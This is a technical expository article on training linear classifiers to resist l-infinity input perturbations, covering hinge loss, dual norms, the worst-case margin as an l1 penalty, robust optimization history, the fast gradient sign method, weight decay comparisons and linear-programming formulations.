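# Training linear classifiers against l-infinity attacks: norm-bounded weights, worst-case hinge loss and linear programming

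## The classifier, the attacker and the training problem

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of their features. Practitioners still use it when inputs have many features and training time matters, typically for document classification. Like a neural network, it is vulnerable to an attacker who knows the weights and can shift every feature slightly in the harmful direction. Each change is too small to notice, but together they add up to a wrong answer. Robust training tries to prevent this by choosing weights that do well on the worst nearby version of each training example, while ordinary training uses only the example itself.

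Most of the current interest began with neural networks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, trace it to 2014 work by Szegedy and colleagues on imperceptible changes to an input that mislead a deep network. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out that the worst nearby input can be hard to find for a network with even one hidden layer. For a linear classifier, we can find it with a line of algebra. If the attacker may shift each coordinate by at most a fixed amount, and the learner uses the hinge loss, the attack amounts to a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Training then becomes a linear program, which standard software solves to the global optimum. The tools for this come from robust optimization, the study of decisions that must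 hold up under uncertain data, which took shape in the 1990s and 2000s.

### Scores, margins and the hinge loss

An input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and its label $y$ is +1 or −1. The classifier consists of a weight vector $w$, also of length $d$, and a number $b$, the bias. It predicts the sign of the score $\langle w, x\rangle + b$, where $\langle w, x\rangle = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$ is the inner product. The points with score zero form the decision boundary, which in two dimensions is a straight line.

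Take $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -0.5$ and the input $x = (0.8, 0.7)$. The score is 1.6 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the classifier predicts +1.

The margin is the label times the score, $y(\langle w, x\rangle + b)$, and it is positive when the prediction is correct. In the example, the margin is 0.4 if the true label is +1 and −0.4 if it is −1.

The hinge loss turns the margin into a cost:

$$\text{hinge loss} = \max(0,\ 1 - \text{margin}).$$

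With label +1, the example has a hinge loss of 0.6 even though the prediction is correct, because the margin is less than 1. With label −1, the loss is 1.4. The loss is zero for margins of at least 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1.

The hinge loss is a convex substitute for the number of mistakes, which would be a more natural measure but is hard to minimize. When no linear classifier gets every training example right, finding the one with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, according to the lecture slides *Machine Learning 7*, which cite Ben-David, Eiron and Long. In practice, this means that no known method runs in a manageable time on every large instance. The hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the margin is zero or negative, so its average is never smaller than the share of mistakes, though it can be much larger.

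### Norms and their duals

The attacker and the learner both work under a size limit, and a norm measures size. For a vector $v$ and a number $p \ge 1$,

$$\|v\|_p = \bigl(|v_1|^p + \dots + |v_d|^p\bigr)^{1/p}.$$

The l1 norm ($p = 1$) adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. The l2 norm is Euclidean length. As $p$ grows, the coordinate with the largest absolute value dominates the norm, and in the limit the l-infinity norm equals that absolute value. For $v = (3, -4)$, the three norms are 7, 5 and 4.

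The unit ball of a norm is the set of vectors of size at most 1. In two dimensions, the l1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, one unit from the centre. The l2 ball is a disc through the same four points. The l-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, just large enough to hold the disc. The square's corner (1, 1) is at Euclidean distance √2 from the centre, and in $d$ dimensions the corresponding distance is √d. An attacker who can change each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image by up to 0.1 can therefore move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

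Every norm has a dual norm, which gives the largest inner product that a vector can have with a member of the unit ball:

$$\|w\|_{q^*} = \max_{\|\delta\|_q \le 1} \langle w, \delta\rangle, \qquad \frac1q + \frac1{q^*} = 1.$$

So l1 and l-infinity are dual to each other, and l2 is dual to itself. Hölder's inequality states the same fact for vectors of any length:

$$|\langle w, \delta\rangle| \le \|w\|_{q^*}\,\|\delta\|_q.$$

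For every $w$, some $\delta$ makes the two sides equal, and it is easy to find by hand. Take $w = (2, -1)$. With $\delta$ in the square, the best choice is the corner (1, −1), which matches the sign of each weight and gives 3, the l1 norm of $w$. With $\delta$ in the disc, the best choice points along $w$ and gives √5, about 2.24. With $\delta$ in the diamond, the best choice changes only the coordinate with the largest weight and gives 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, uses the sign-matching choice to derive the strongest l-infinity attack on any differentiable loss, to first order. A linear score has no higher-order terms, so the attack on it is exact.

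### What the attacker may do

In the setup of Yin and colleagues, the learner receives clean training examples and chooses a classifier. The attacker then sees the finished classifier, including its weights (a "white-box" attack), and replaces each new input $x$ with some $x + \delta$, where $\|\delta\|_q \le \varepsilon$. Here ε is the attack radius and $q$ specifies which norm is used. With $q = \infty$, each coordinate may move by up to ε, independently of the others. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, focus on this case because it is the most used in practice.

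In the running example, with label +1 and ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the first coordinate and raises the second. The input becomes (0.7, 0.8), the margin drops from 0.4 to 0.1, and the hinge loss rises to 0.9. With ε = 0.2, the input becomes (0.6, 0.9), the margin is −0.2, and the prediction flips. Each of these is a worst-case margin, the smallest margin the attacker can force at that ε. The robust error of a classifier is the share of examples whose worst-case margin is zero or below.

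This threat differs from corrupted training data, where somebody tampers with the examples before the learner sees them. Awasthi and colleagues distinguish the two, and note that statisticians and computer scientists had studied training-set corruption widely while the theory of test-time attacks was still limited. The threat also differs from wrong labels, because the attacker changes $x$ and never $y$. The learner treats every training label as correct, so a mislabelled example far on the wrong side of the boundary incurs a large loss, because the hinge loss has no upper bound.

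This assumes that the correct label stays the same when the input is shifted, which is usually reasonable for small ε. But if two examples with opposite labels lie within 2ε of each other in the attack norm, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, and then no classifier can get both right.

Data are robustly separable if some linear classifier has robust error zero on them. Feng and Paudice give a small example with two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1, a classifier without bias, and radius 1/4. The weights (1, 0) give each point a margin of 1/2, which the attacker can lower only to 1/4. At radius 1/2, the attacker can move the first point to the origin, where every classifier without bias has score zero, so the two points are no longer robustly separable.

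### The training problem

The learner cannot know future inputs, so it rehearses the attack on the $n$ training examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$. The robust empirical risk is the average of the largest losses that the attacker could cause, and the learner looks for the weights that make it smallest:

$$\min_{b,\ \|w\|_p \le W}\ \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_q \le \varepsilon}\ \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i(\langle w, x_i + \delta_i\rangle + b)\bigr).$$

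The minimum is outside the maximum because the learner chooses $w$ and $b$ first, and the attacker then chooses a separate shift $\delta_i$ for each example. Because the hinge loss never rises as the margin rises, the shift that minimizes the margin also maximizes the loss. The inner maximum is therefore the hinge loss of the worst-case margin. Awasthi and colleagues use the same step for any non-increasing loss, and give the hinge, logistic and exponential losses as examples. Feng and Paudice use the logistic loss, which is similar to the hinge loss but smooth and always positive.

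The robust empirical risk is never smaller than the robust error on the training set, by the same argument as for ordinary mistakes. The goal is a low risk on new inputs from the same source, and a low training risk is only a means to it.

Yin et al. and Awasthi et al. leave out the bias. The objective in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) includes it and is jointly convex in the weights and bias. Adding a coordinate fixed at 1 to every input also makes the bias part of $w$, but then the attacker must not be able to change that coordinate, and $b$ counts toward the norm bound on $w$.

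### Why the weights need a budget

The condition $\|w\|_p \le W$ limits the size of the weights. Without it, the learner could scale up $w$ and $b$ freely, which changes the hinge loss but not the predictions. In the running example, multiplying $w$ and $b$ by 2.5 leaves the decision boundary and every prediction unchanged, but raises the example's margin from 0.4 to 1 and lowers its hinge loss from 0.6 to 0. If the label were −1, the loss would rise from 1.4 to 2.

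On robustly separable data, a learner with no bound on the weight norm can scale up any robust separator until all losses are zero. The risk then no longer distinguishes a boundary that barely clears the attacked examples from one that clears them comfortably. Bounding the weight norm by $W$ prevents this. By Hölder's inequality, a classifier with weight norm $W$ reaches margin 1 exactly at the points that lie a distance $1/W$ from the boundary, measured in the norm dual to the weight norm. Zero loss therefore requires the attacked examples to be at least $1/W$ from the boundary, and this distance grows as $W$ shrinks.

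The hinge loss can require a larger margin than the weight bound allows. Without a bias, no margin can exceed $W$ times the dual norm of the input. If that product is below 1 for every training example, no example reaches the flat part of the hinge, and the learner maximizes the average worst-case margin. Examples that are already safe then influence the boundary as much as those still at risk.

Papers differ in how they impose the limit. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) requires the l1 norm of $w$ to be at most 1. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) instead adds λ times the squared l2 norm of $w$ to the objective. Any $w$ that minimizes this penalized objective also minimizes the unpenalized risk among all vectors whose l2 norm is no larger than its own. Each λ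 therefore corresponds to some limit on the l2 norm, but that limit depends on the data.

### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $d$, $n$ | number of input coordinates; number of training examples |
| $q$, ε | attack norm; attack radius |
| $p$, $W$ | weight norm; budget |
| $p^*$, $q^*$ | dual exponents, with $1/p + 1/p^* = 1$ and $1/q + 1/q^* = 1$ |

Notation differs between papers, and confusingly, the same letter can have different meanings. Yin and colleagues fix the attack norm at l-infinity and write $q$ for the dual exponent of $p$, so a factor $d^{1/q}$ in their bounds is $d^{1/p^*}$ in the table's notation. Awasthi and colleagues write $r$ for the attack norm and $m$ for the number of examples, and mark dual exponents with a star. Feng and Paudice write $p$ for the attack norm, $c$ for the radius and $N$ for the number of examples.

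### Linear and second-order cone programs

A linear program asks for the smallest value of a linear function of some variables $z$, subject to linear inequalities:

$$\text{minimize } \langle c, z\rangle \quad \text{subject to } \langle a_k, z\rangle \le h_k,\quad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

In a linear program, the permitted points form a region with flat sides, like the diamond and the square. A second-order cone program also allows conditions of the form $\|A_k z + g_k\|_2 \le \langle c_k, z\rangle + h_k$, which can describe round regions such as the disc. The norms chosen for the attack and the budget therefore determine which kind of program the learner must solve.

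Both kinds of problem are convex, which makes a global optimum attainable. If a better permitted point exists anywhere, the whole line segment from the current point to it is also permitted, and the objective is lower along that segment than at the current point. Some better points therefore lie right beside the current one, so a point that no neighbour beats is a global optimum. Nonconvex problems lack this guarantee. For them, *Convex Optimization* (Boyd and Vandenberghe, 2004) describes a choice between fast methods that may find only a local optimum and global methods whose worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

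Interior-point methods solve linear programs and many other convex problems quickly, which convexity alone does not guarantee. They replace the inequality constraints with a smooth penalty that grows without bound near the boundary of the feasible region, minimize the sum of this penalty and $t$ times the objective by Newton's method, then increase $t$ and repeat. For a linear program with $K$ inequalities, the objective value at the end of each round is at most $K/t$ above the true optimum. In 1984 Karmarkar gave an interior-point method that solves linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations needed for a given accuracy grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nesterov and Nemirovski extended the theory to other convex problems, including second-order cone programs, in their 1994 book. According to Boyd and Vandenberghe, interior-point methods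 usually take between 10 and 100 Newton steps, and a desktop computer of 2004 could solve a linear program with hundreds of variables and thousands of constraints in seconds.

The robust training problem is also convex, because the loss is convex in $w$ and $b$ for each fixed set of shifts, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. With an l-infinity attack and an l1 budget, the worst shift is always at a corner of the attacker's cube, so the problem can be written directly as a linear program with one inequality for each pair of training example and corner. But a cube in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners, so 784-pixel images would require about $10^{236}$ inequalities per training example.

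## How the worst case became a norm penalty, 2003 to 2014

For a given example and weight vector, the learner needs to consider only one of those corners. The signs of the weights determine which corner is best for the attacker, and moving there lowers the margin by exactly ε times the l1 norm of the weights. The inner maximum of the training problem therefore reduces to a short formula. Researchers in robust optimization used this formula in the early 2000s to protect classifiers from measurement error, and it reappeared in 2014 in work on attacks against neural networks.

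### The worst-case margin

Write $m = y(\langle w, x\rangle + b)$ for the margin on the clean input. A shift δ changes it to

$$y(\langle w, x+\delta\rangle + b) = m + y\langle w, \delta\rangle.$$

Only the last term depends on δ. By Hölder's inequality it is at least $-\varepsilon\|w\|_{q^*}$ whenever $\|\delta\|_q \le \varepsilon$, and some permitted δ reaches that value. Therefore

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_q \le \varepsilon} y(\langle w, x+\delta\rangle + b) = m - \varepsilon\|w\|_{q^*}.$$

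For the l-infinity attack we can check this one coordinate at a time. Coordinate $j$ adds $y\,w_j\delta_j$ to the margin. Since $|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon$, this is never below $-\varepsilon|w_j|$, and it equals $-\varepsilon|w_j|$ when $\delta_j = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_j)$. The coordinates do not compete for a common allowance, so the attacker can make the worst choice in all of them at once. The attack and its effect are

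$$\delta = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad \text{worst-case margin} = m - \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

In the running example, $w = (2, -1)$ has l1 norm 3 and the clean margin is 0.4. At ε = 0.1 the formula gives 0.4 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.1, the value found earlier by moving the input. The shift does not depend on $x$, so the attacker adds the same vector to every input with label +1 and its negative to every input with label −1.

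In the same way, an l2 attacker lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ and an l1 attacker by $\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty$.

The worst-case margin reaches zero when $\varepsilon = m/\|w\|_1$, so this ratio is the l-infinity distance from a correctly classified input to the boundary. In the running example it is 0.4/3, or about 0.13, which is why the prediction stayed the same at ε = 0.1 and flipped at ε = 0.2.

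The smallest margin gives the largest value of any non-increasing loss $\ell(m)$, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_q \le \varepsilon} \ell\bigl(m + y\langle w,\delta\rangle\bigr) = \ell\bigl(m - \varepsilon\|w\|_{q^*}\bigr).$$

Against an l-infinity attack, the common losses become:

| Loss | On the clean input | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| hinge | $\max(0, 1 - m)$ | $\max(0, 1 - m + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)$ |
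| logistic | $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ | $\log(1 + e^{-m + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1})$ |
| exponential | $e^{-m}$ | $e^{\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}\, e^{-m}$ |
| error count | 1 if $m \le 0$, else 0 | 1 if $m \le \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, else 0 |

The proof needs the loss to be non-increasing in the margin $m$, but not convex or smooth, so it also covers the error count. It doesn't cover the squared loss $(1-m)^2$, which increases once the margin passes 1, so beyond that point the attacker does the most damage by raising the margin. The worst-case squared loss is $(|1-m| + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)^2$.

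With the exponential loss, the attack multiplies the loss on every example by the same factor, so the logarithm of the robust risk is the logarithm of the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. With the hinge and logistic losses, the norm stays inside the loss function.

### Robust optimization and interval data

Robust optimization used the same algebra before anyone applied it to attacks. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, describe the field's basic method: specify a set that contains the true data, require the solution to satisfy every constraint for all data in the set, and judge the solution by its worst objective value there. They call the resulting problem the robust counterpart. Its guarantee covers only data inside the set.

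Their opening example, a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from a public test library, shows how much small errors can matter. One constraint has coefficients such as −15.79081, which presumably came from measurements or forecasts. If each such coefficient may be off by 0.1%, the computed optimum can violate the constraint by 104.9, or about 450% of the constraint's right-hand side. That figure is a weighted l1 norm, equal to 0.1% of the sum of the absolute values of each uncertain coefficient times its variable. As with the attacker's shift, many tiny errors add up because they all push in the harmful direction. Across the library's problems, solutions made robust to 0.1% errors worsened the objective by less than 1%.

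In classification, the uncertain data are the training inputs. El Ghaoui (2002), in *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, a set of workshop slides, places a cube of radius ρ around each training input and looks for the largest ρ at which a linear classifier can still separate the two classes of cubes. By the identity above, a classifier separates the cubes if every training margin is at least $\rho\|w\|_1$. We may rescale $w$ and $b$ so that the smallest margin is 1, and the condition becomes $\rho \le 1/\|w\|_1$. The largest cubes therefore come from

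$$\min_{w,b}\ \|w\|_1 \quad \text{subject to}\quad y_i(\langle w, x_i\rangle + b) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i,$$

which is a linear program. With spheres in place of cubes, the l2 norm replaces the l1 norm, and the problem becomes the original support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training inputs. So the ordinary SVM was already robust in this sense, against Euclidean shifts of the largest size that the data allow.

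This version works only on separable data, and ρ is a result of the optimization. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis handled the case in which the user sets the uncertainty and the classes may overlap. In *Robust Classification with Interval Data*, a Berkeley technical report of 2003, they assumed that feature $j$ of example $i$ lies within $\rho\sigma_{ij}$ of its recorded value, where $\sigma_{ij}$ is a known error size and ρ scales all the errors together. Their worst-case hinge loss is

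$$\sum_{i=1}^n \max\Bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i(\langle w, x_i\rangle + b) + \rho\sum_{j=1}^d \sigma_{ij}|w_j|\Bigr).$$

With every $\sigma_{ij} = 1$ and ρ = ε, this is $n$ times the robust empirical risk for the l-infinity attack. The report deals with imprecise measurements, not an attacker, but the mathematics is the same. Allowing a different $\sigma_{ij}$ for each entry is also more flexible than using a single ε, because a feature with twice the error gets twice the penalty on its weight. *Interval Data Classification under Partial Information*, a later paper that cites the report, replaces the worst case with chance constraints, which must hold only with a specified probability.

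### Inside or outside the hinge

An l1 norm next to a hinge loss looks like ordinary regularization, in which the learner adds a penalty on large weights to avoid overfitting. The two differ in where the norm goes:

$$\text{inside: } \max(0,\ 1 - m + \varepsilon\|w\|_1), \qquad \text{outside: } \max(0,\ 1 - m) + \lambda\|w\|_1.$$

Take $\|w\|_1 = 3$ and ε = λ = 0.1, so that the penalty term is 0.3 in both.

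| Clean margin $m$ | Penalty inside | Penalty outside |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 |

The two versions are identical up to a margin of 1. Above that, the inside version falls, reaching zero once the attacker can no longer push the margin below 1, while the outside version stays at 0.3. With ε = λ, the outside version exceeds the inside one by $\min(m - 1,\ \varepsilon\|w\|_1)$ on each example whose margin $m$ is above 1.

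This affects how strongly training penalizes large weights. If the l1 norm rises by a small amount while the clean margins stay fixed, the average loss with the penalty outside the hinge rises by λ times that amount. With the penalty inside the hinge, the average loss rises by ε times that amount, multiplied by the share of examples whose worst-case margin is below 1. The two penalties therefore act almost alike on noisy data where most examples fall below that margin. On easy data, the inside penalty weakens as more examples reach the margin, and it can vanish if the data is robustly separable. It then puts no limit on the weights, so the training problem still needs the budget $W$.

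The solutions can differ even with one feature, zero bias and two training inputs, 2 with label +1 and −2 with label −1. Both margins are $2w$. With ε = 0.5, the inside loss is $\max(0, 1 - 1.5w)$ for positive $w$, which is zero for every $w \ge 2/3$. With λ = 0.5, the outside loss is $\max(0, 1 - 2w) + 0.5w$ for positive $w$, and its only minimum is at $w = 0.5$. All of these classifiers have their boundary at zero, so they make the same predictions. With more features, the penalty also affects the boundary's direction, because it determines how much training loss the learner accepts in exchange for a smaller norm.

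### A shared limit on the perturbations

*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2009) showed that adding a norm penalty outside the hinge loss also gives the exact worst case against an attacker whose total shift across all training examples is limited. Earlier robust classifiers let every example shift by its maximum at the same time, which Xu and colleagues thought too conservative for noise.

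Their theorem has two conditions. The shifts must share a single limit, $\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_q \le C$, and the training data must be non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every example right. Then the problems

$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_q \le C}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i(\langle w, x_i + \delta_i\rangle + b)\bigr)$$

and

$$\min_{w,b}\ C\|w\|_{q^*} + \sum_{i=1}^n \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i(\langle w, x_i\rangle + b)\bigr)$$

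are equivalent. The l-infinity norm for the shifts yields an l1 penalty. The l2 norm yields the usual SVM penalty, apart from the square that the standard SVM puts on the norm. As Xu and colleagues note, squaring only changes the value of the trade-off parameter. They credit Bertsimas and Fertis with finding the equivalence independently in 2008.

The proof bounds the increase in hinge loss and then shows that the attacker can reach the bound. For fixed $w$ and $b$, a shift of norm $s$ lowers one example's margin by at most $s\|w\|_{q^*}$, so it raises that example's hinge loss by at most the same amount. The norms of all the shifts sum to at most $C$, so the total loss can rise by at most $C\|w\|_{q^*}$. The attacker can reach this bound by applying a worst-case shift of norm $C$ to a single example with margin at most 1, since any decrease in that margin raises the loss by the same amount.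 Non-separable data always contain such an example, because every classifier leaves some example with a margin of zero or below.

So the worst case is the same whether the attacker may divide $C$ among the examples or must apply it to one. Xu and colleagues prove this for every set of shifts between these two extremes. The shifts allowed for a single example can form any bounded set that contains zero and extends equally far in opposite directions. They also allow the learner to add any further penalty.

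On separable data the equivalence can fail. For the earlier inputs 2 and −2, both margins are 2 at $w = 1$. Even if the attacker applies its total perturbation of $C = 1$ to one example, that example's margin is still 1, so the robust loss is zero, while the penalized loss is 1. The penalized loss is smallest at $w = 0.5$, where the robust loss is 0.5. For separable data the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the robust loss, as Xu and colleagues remark for SVMs that use a nonlinear feature map.

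To compare this attacker with the one in the training problem, we can set $C = n\varepsilon$ and divide the total loss by $n$, which makes the outside penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_{q^*}$. The shared limit permits everything that the individual limits permit, since $n$ shifts of size at most $\varepsilon$ add up to at most $n\varepsilon$. It also lets the attacker move one example by $n\varepsilon$ and leave the others alone. The outside penalty with $\lambda = \varepsilon$ therefore guards against a stronger attacker than the inside penalty does. Xu and colleagues call the individual limits the conservative choice because they use the same $C$ in both cases, and a limit of $C$ on the whole sample allows much less total movement than a limit of $C$ on each example.

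The appropriate attacker depends on where the shifts come from. Measurement errors in a data set seldom all reach their maximum in the worst direction, so a limit on their total makes sense. If the total disturbance is random with a known distribution, Xu and colleagues suggest using its mean as $C$, which avoids trying out several values for the penalty. An attacker who alters inputs after training can move each one by ε regardless of the others, so the inside penalty is the exact one for that threat.

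Xu and colleagues also used the idea to explain why SVMs predict well on new data even when nobody attacks them. They treat the test set as a shifted copy of the training set. If most test examples can be paired with a training example that has the same label and lies within Euclidean distance $c$, the classifier's error rate on new inputs is at most $c\|w\|_2$, plus the average hinge loss on the training set, plus a term for the unpaired examples. This last term goes to zero as the sample grows, but the proof guarantees only a very slow rate, because it divides the input space into cells of side $c/\sqrt d$ and needs more examples than cells. With ten features between 0 and 1 and $c = 0.1$, there are about $10^{15}$ cells for each label. The proof therefore shows that training works in the limit, but it gives no useful bound for a sample of realistic size.

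### The fast gradient sign method

The l1 term reappeared in 2014 in research on image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) asked why tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. Earlier explanations relied on the extreme nonlinearity of such networks, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that linear models have the same weakness. If the average absolute weight stays the same as the number of features grows, the attacker's effect on the score, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, grows in proportion to that number, even though no feature changes by more than ε.

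Suppose all 784 weights of a classifier for 28 by 28 images have absolute value 0.1, and ε = 0.25. The worst shift changes the score by 0.25 × 784 × 0.1 = 19.6. If we instead add or subtract 0.25 at random in each pixel, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is 0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack, in both testing and training.

To attack a network, Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keep only the sign of each coordinate, and take one step of size ε:

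$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}\bigr).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. For a linear model with loss $\ell(m)$, the gradient is $\ell'(m)\,y\,w$. The logistic loss always falls as the margin rises, so $\ell'(m)$ is negative and the step is $-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the worst shift derived above. The method is therefore exact for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss.

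The hinge loss is flat beyond margin 1, so its gradient there is zero and the method produces no shift. An example with margin 1.1 and $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.3$ would appear to have zero loss, although its worst-case loss is 0.2. Using the gradient of the score instead of the gradient of the loss avoids this problem.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a logistic regression trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The model misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the attacked images at ε = 0.25. Because the attack is exact for this model, no other attack with the same ε could cause more errors.

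They then put the worst shift into the training loss and obtained the logistic formula in the table above, $\log(1 + e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - m})$. Their printed version multiplies the whole exponent by $y$, including the norm. That is correct for label +1, but for label −1 it would reward large weights instead of penalizing them.

### Adversarial training against weight decay

Training on attacked inputs is called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues compared it with l1 weight decay, the outside penalty $\lambda\|w\|_1$. They regarded weight decay as more pessimistic because it never fades, whereas the inside penalty can fade once the model classifies the training examples with confidence. With the logistic loss, the inside penalty fades gradually, and at a worst-case margin of 5 its gradient is less than 1% of its full size. If the model fits the data badly, the inside penalty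 stays near full strength and makes the fit worse.

They concluded that weight decay needs a coefficient smaller than ε. Their evidence came from maxout networks, a type of neural network, trained on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25. When they applied l1 weight decay to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the network with over 5% error on the training set, while smaller coefficients did not help. This is weak evidence about linear classifiers. In a network with several layers, the l1 norm of the first layer's weights does not measure how far an attacker can move the output, so a given coefficient may be far too large or far too small.

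Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, returned to the linear model and the 3-versus-7 task. They started the weights at the average 3 minus the average 7 and trained with l2 weight decay. The error under attack at ε = 0.25 fell from 99% to 59%, while the error on clean images rose from 1.6% to 4%. With random starting weights and a larger coefficient, the error under attack was 43% with l1 decay and 64% with l2 decay, with clean error still near 4%. l1 decay should do better against an l-infinity attack because the l1 norm is dual to the l-infinity norm. An even larger l1 coefficient reduced the error under attack to 25%.

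So an outside penalty can make a linear classifier considerably more robust, though it lowers clean accuracy somewhat. These figures compare weight decay with a model without it, so they don't show whether training on the exact worst case would have done better. We also can't compare the coefficients directly with ε, because they must be on some other scale. The values for l1 decay were 3.25 and 32, and a plain $\lambda\|w\|_1$ with λ that large, added to the average logistic loss with pixels between 0 and 1, would force every weight to zero.

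Galloway and colleagues describe adversarial training as translating each input by a fixed amount toward the other class, and weight decay as changing the scale on which the loss measures distance from the boundary. They preferred l2 decay despite its worse score because they did not want a model tuned to one attack norm at one radius. That concern is reasonable when the attack is unknown, but if the threat is an l-infinity shift of known size, the l1 norm inside the loss is the correct penalty.

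*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) also found the 2014 assessment of weight decay too negative for small networks. A small convolutional network trained on MNIST with strong l2 decay took larger input changes to fool than the same network trained with weak decay. The paper does not present strong decay as a complete defense.

### Where the formula stops being exact

The identity assumes that the attacker may use the whole cube around each input. Pixel values often have to stay between 0 and 1, and near the edge of that range the attacker has less room. In the running example, with $x = (0.8, 0.7)$ and ε = 0.4, the worst shift would raise the second coordinate to 1.1. If it must stop at 1, the worst-case margin is −0.7 instead of −0.8. In general, the margin falls by

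$$\sum_{j=1}^d |w_j|\,\min(\varepsilon, r_j),$$

where the room $r_j$ is $x_j$ if the attacker wants to lower the coordinate ($y\,w_j > 0$) and $1 - x_j$ if the attacker wants to raise it.

The penalty now varies between examples and depends on the signs of the weights as well as their sizes. It differs greatly from $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ for black-and-white images, because each pixel can move in only one direction. If half of the absolute weight lies on pixels that cannot move in the harmful direction, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ overstates the damage by a factor of two. That formula is still an upper bound, and the exact penalty is still convex and piecewise linear in $w$, so a linear program can handle it.

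With several classes, the classifier has a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. An attacker who wants class $k$ to beat the true class $c$ works against the difference of the two scores, so the worst-case margin against $k$ is

$$\langle w_c - w_k,\ x\rangle + b_c - b_k - \varepsilon\|w_c - w_k\|_1.$$

The input is safe if this is positive for every rival $k$. The test is exact because the attacker needs only one rival to beat the correct class. A hinge loss that counts only the most dangerous rival is also exact. Ordinary weight decay penalizes each class's own weights, although only the differences between classes matter. Adding the same vector to every $w_k$ changes the norms but not the predictions.

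Losses that combine all the rivals, such as the softmax loss common in neural networks, have no such exact formula. Suppose the true class has weights (0, 0) and two rivals have weights (1, 1) and (−1, 1). An attacker can raise either rival's score by 2ε, but the two rivals require opposite shifts of the first coordinate. Any single shift therefore raises the two scores by at most 2ε in total, but adding the separate worst cases gives 4ε. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same objection to l1 weight decay for softmax models, because it in effect treats each output as if the attacker could disturb it independently.

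For nonlinear models, the gradient changes as the input moves, so one step based on its sign can miss the worst point. For example, a single-feature model with score $(x + 0.1)^2 - 0.005$ has a margin of 0.005 on an input at $x = 0$ with label +1. With ε = 0.5, the fast gradient sign method moves the input to −0.5, which increases the margin to 0.155. At $x = -0.1$, which is also within ε of the original input, the margin is −0.005 and the prediction is wrong.

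A network's error rate under this attack is therefore only a lower bound on its robust error. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error under the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. A stronger attack within the same radius could raise the network's error above 17.9%, whereas for a linear classifier the fast gradient sign method already gives the robust error.

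An SVM with a nonlinear feature map is still linear in the mapped features, and Xu and colleagues extend their theorem to it by applying the shifts after the mapping. The penalty gives the worst case exactly as long as the mapped data are non-separable. Some common maps, including the Gaussian kernel's, make all training data separable, and the penalty is then only an upper bound. Also, an attacker changes the original input, and not every shift of the mapped features corresponds to such a change.

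## Writing robust training as a linear program

The hinge loss and the l1 norm are both piecewise linear, so adding a few variables turns them into linear constraints. Training against an l-infinity attack therefore needs just one inequality per training example. Linear programs for ordinary classification are much older than the work on attacks, and the robust program differs from one of them by a single term.

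### Earlier linear programs for classification

Mangasarian (2003), in *Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming*, traces the approach to his own 1965 paper on separable data and F. W. Smith's 1968 extension to overlapping classes. Bennett and Mangasarian (1991 technical report, published in a journal in 1992) proposed a more general version in *Robust Linear Programming Discrimination of Two Linearly Inseparable Sets*. Their program averages the hinge loss within each class and minimizes the sum of the two averages, so a small class counts as much as a large one. Despite the word "robust" in the title, the program does not include an attacker or uncertain inputs, and it puts no limit on the weights.

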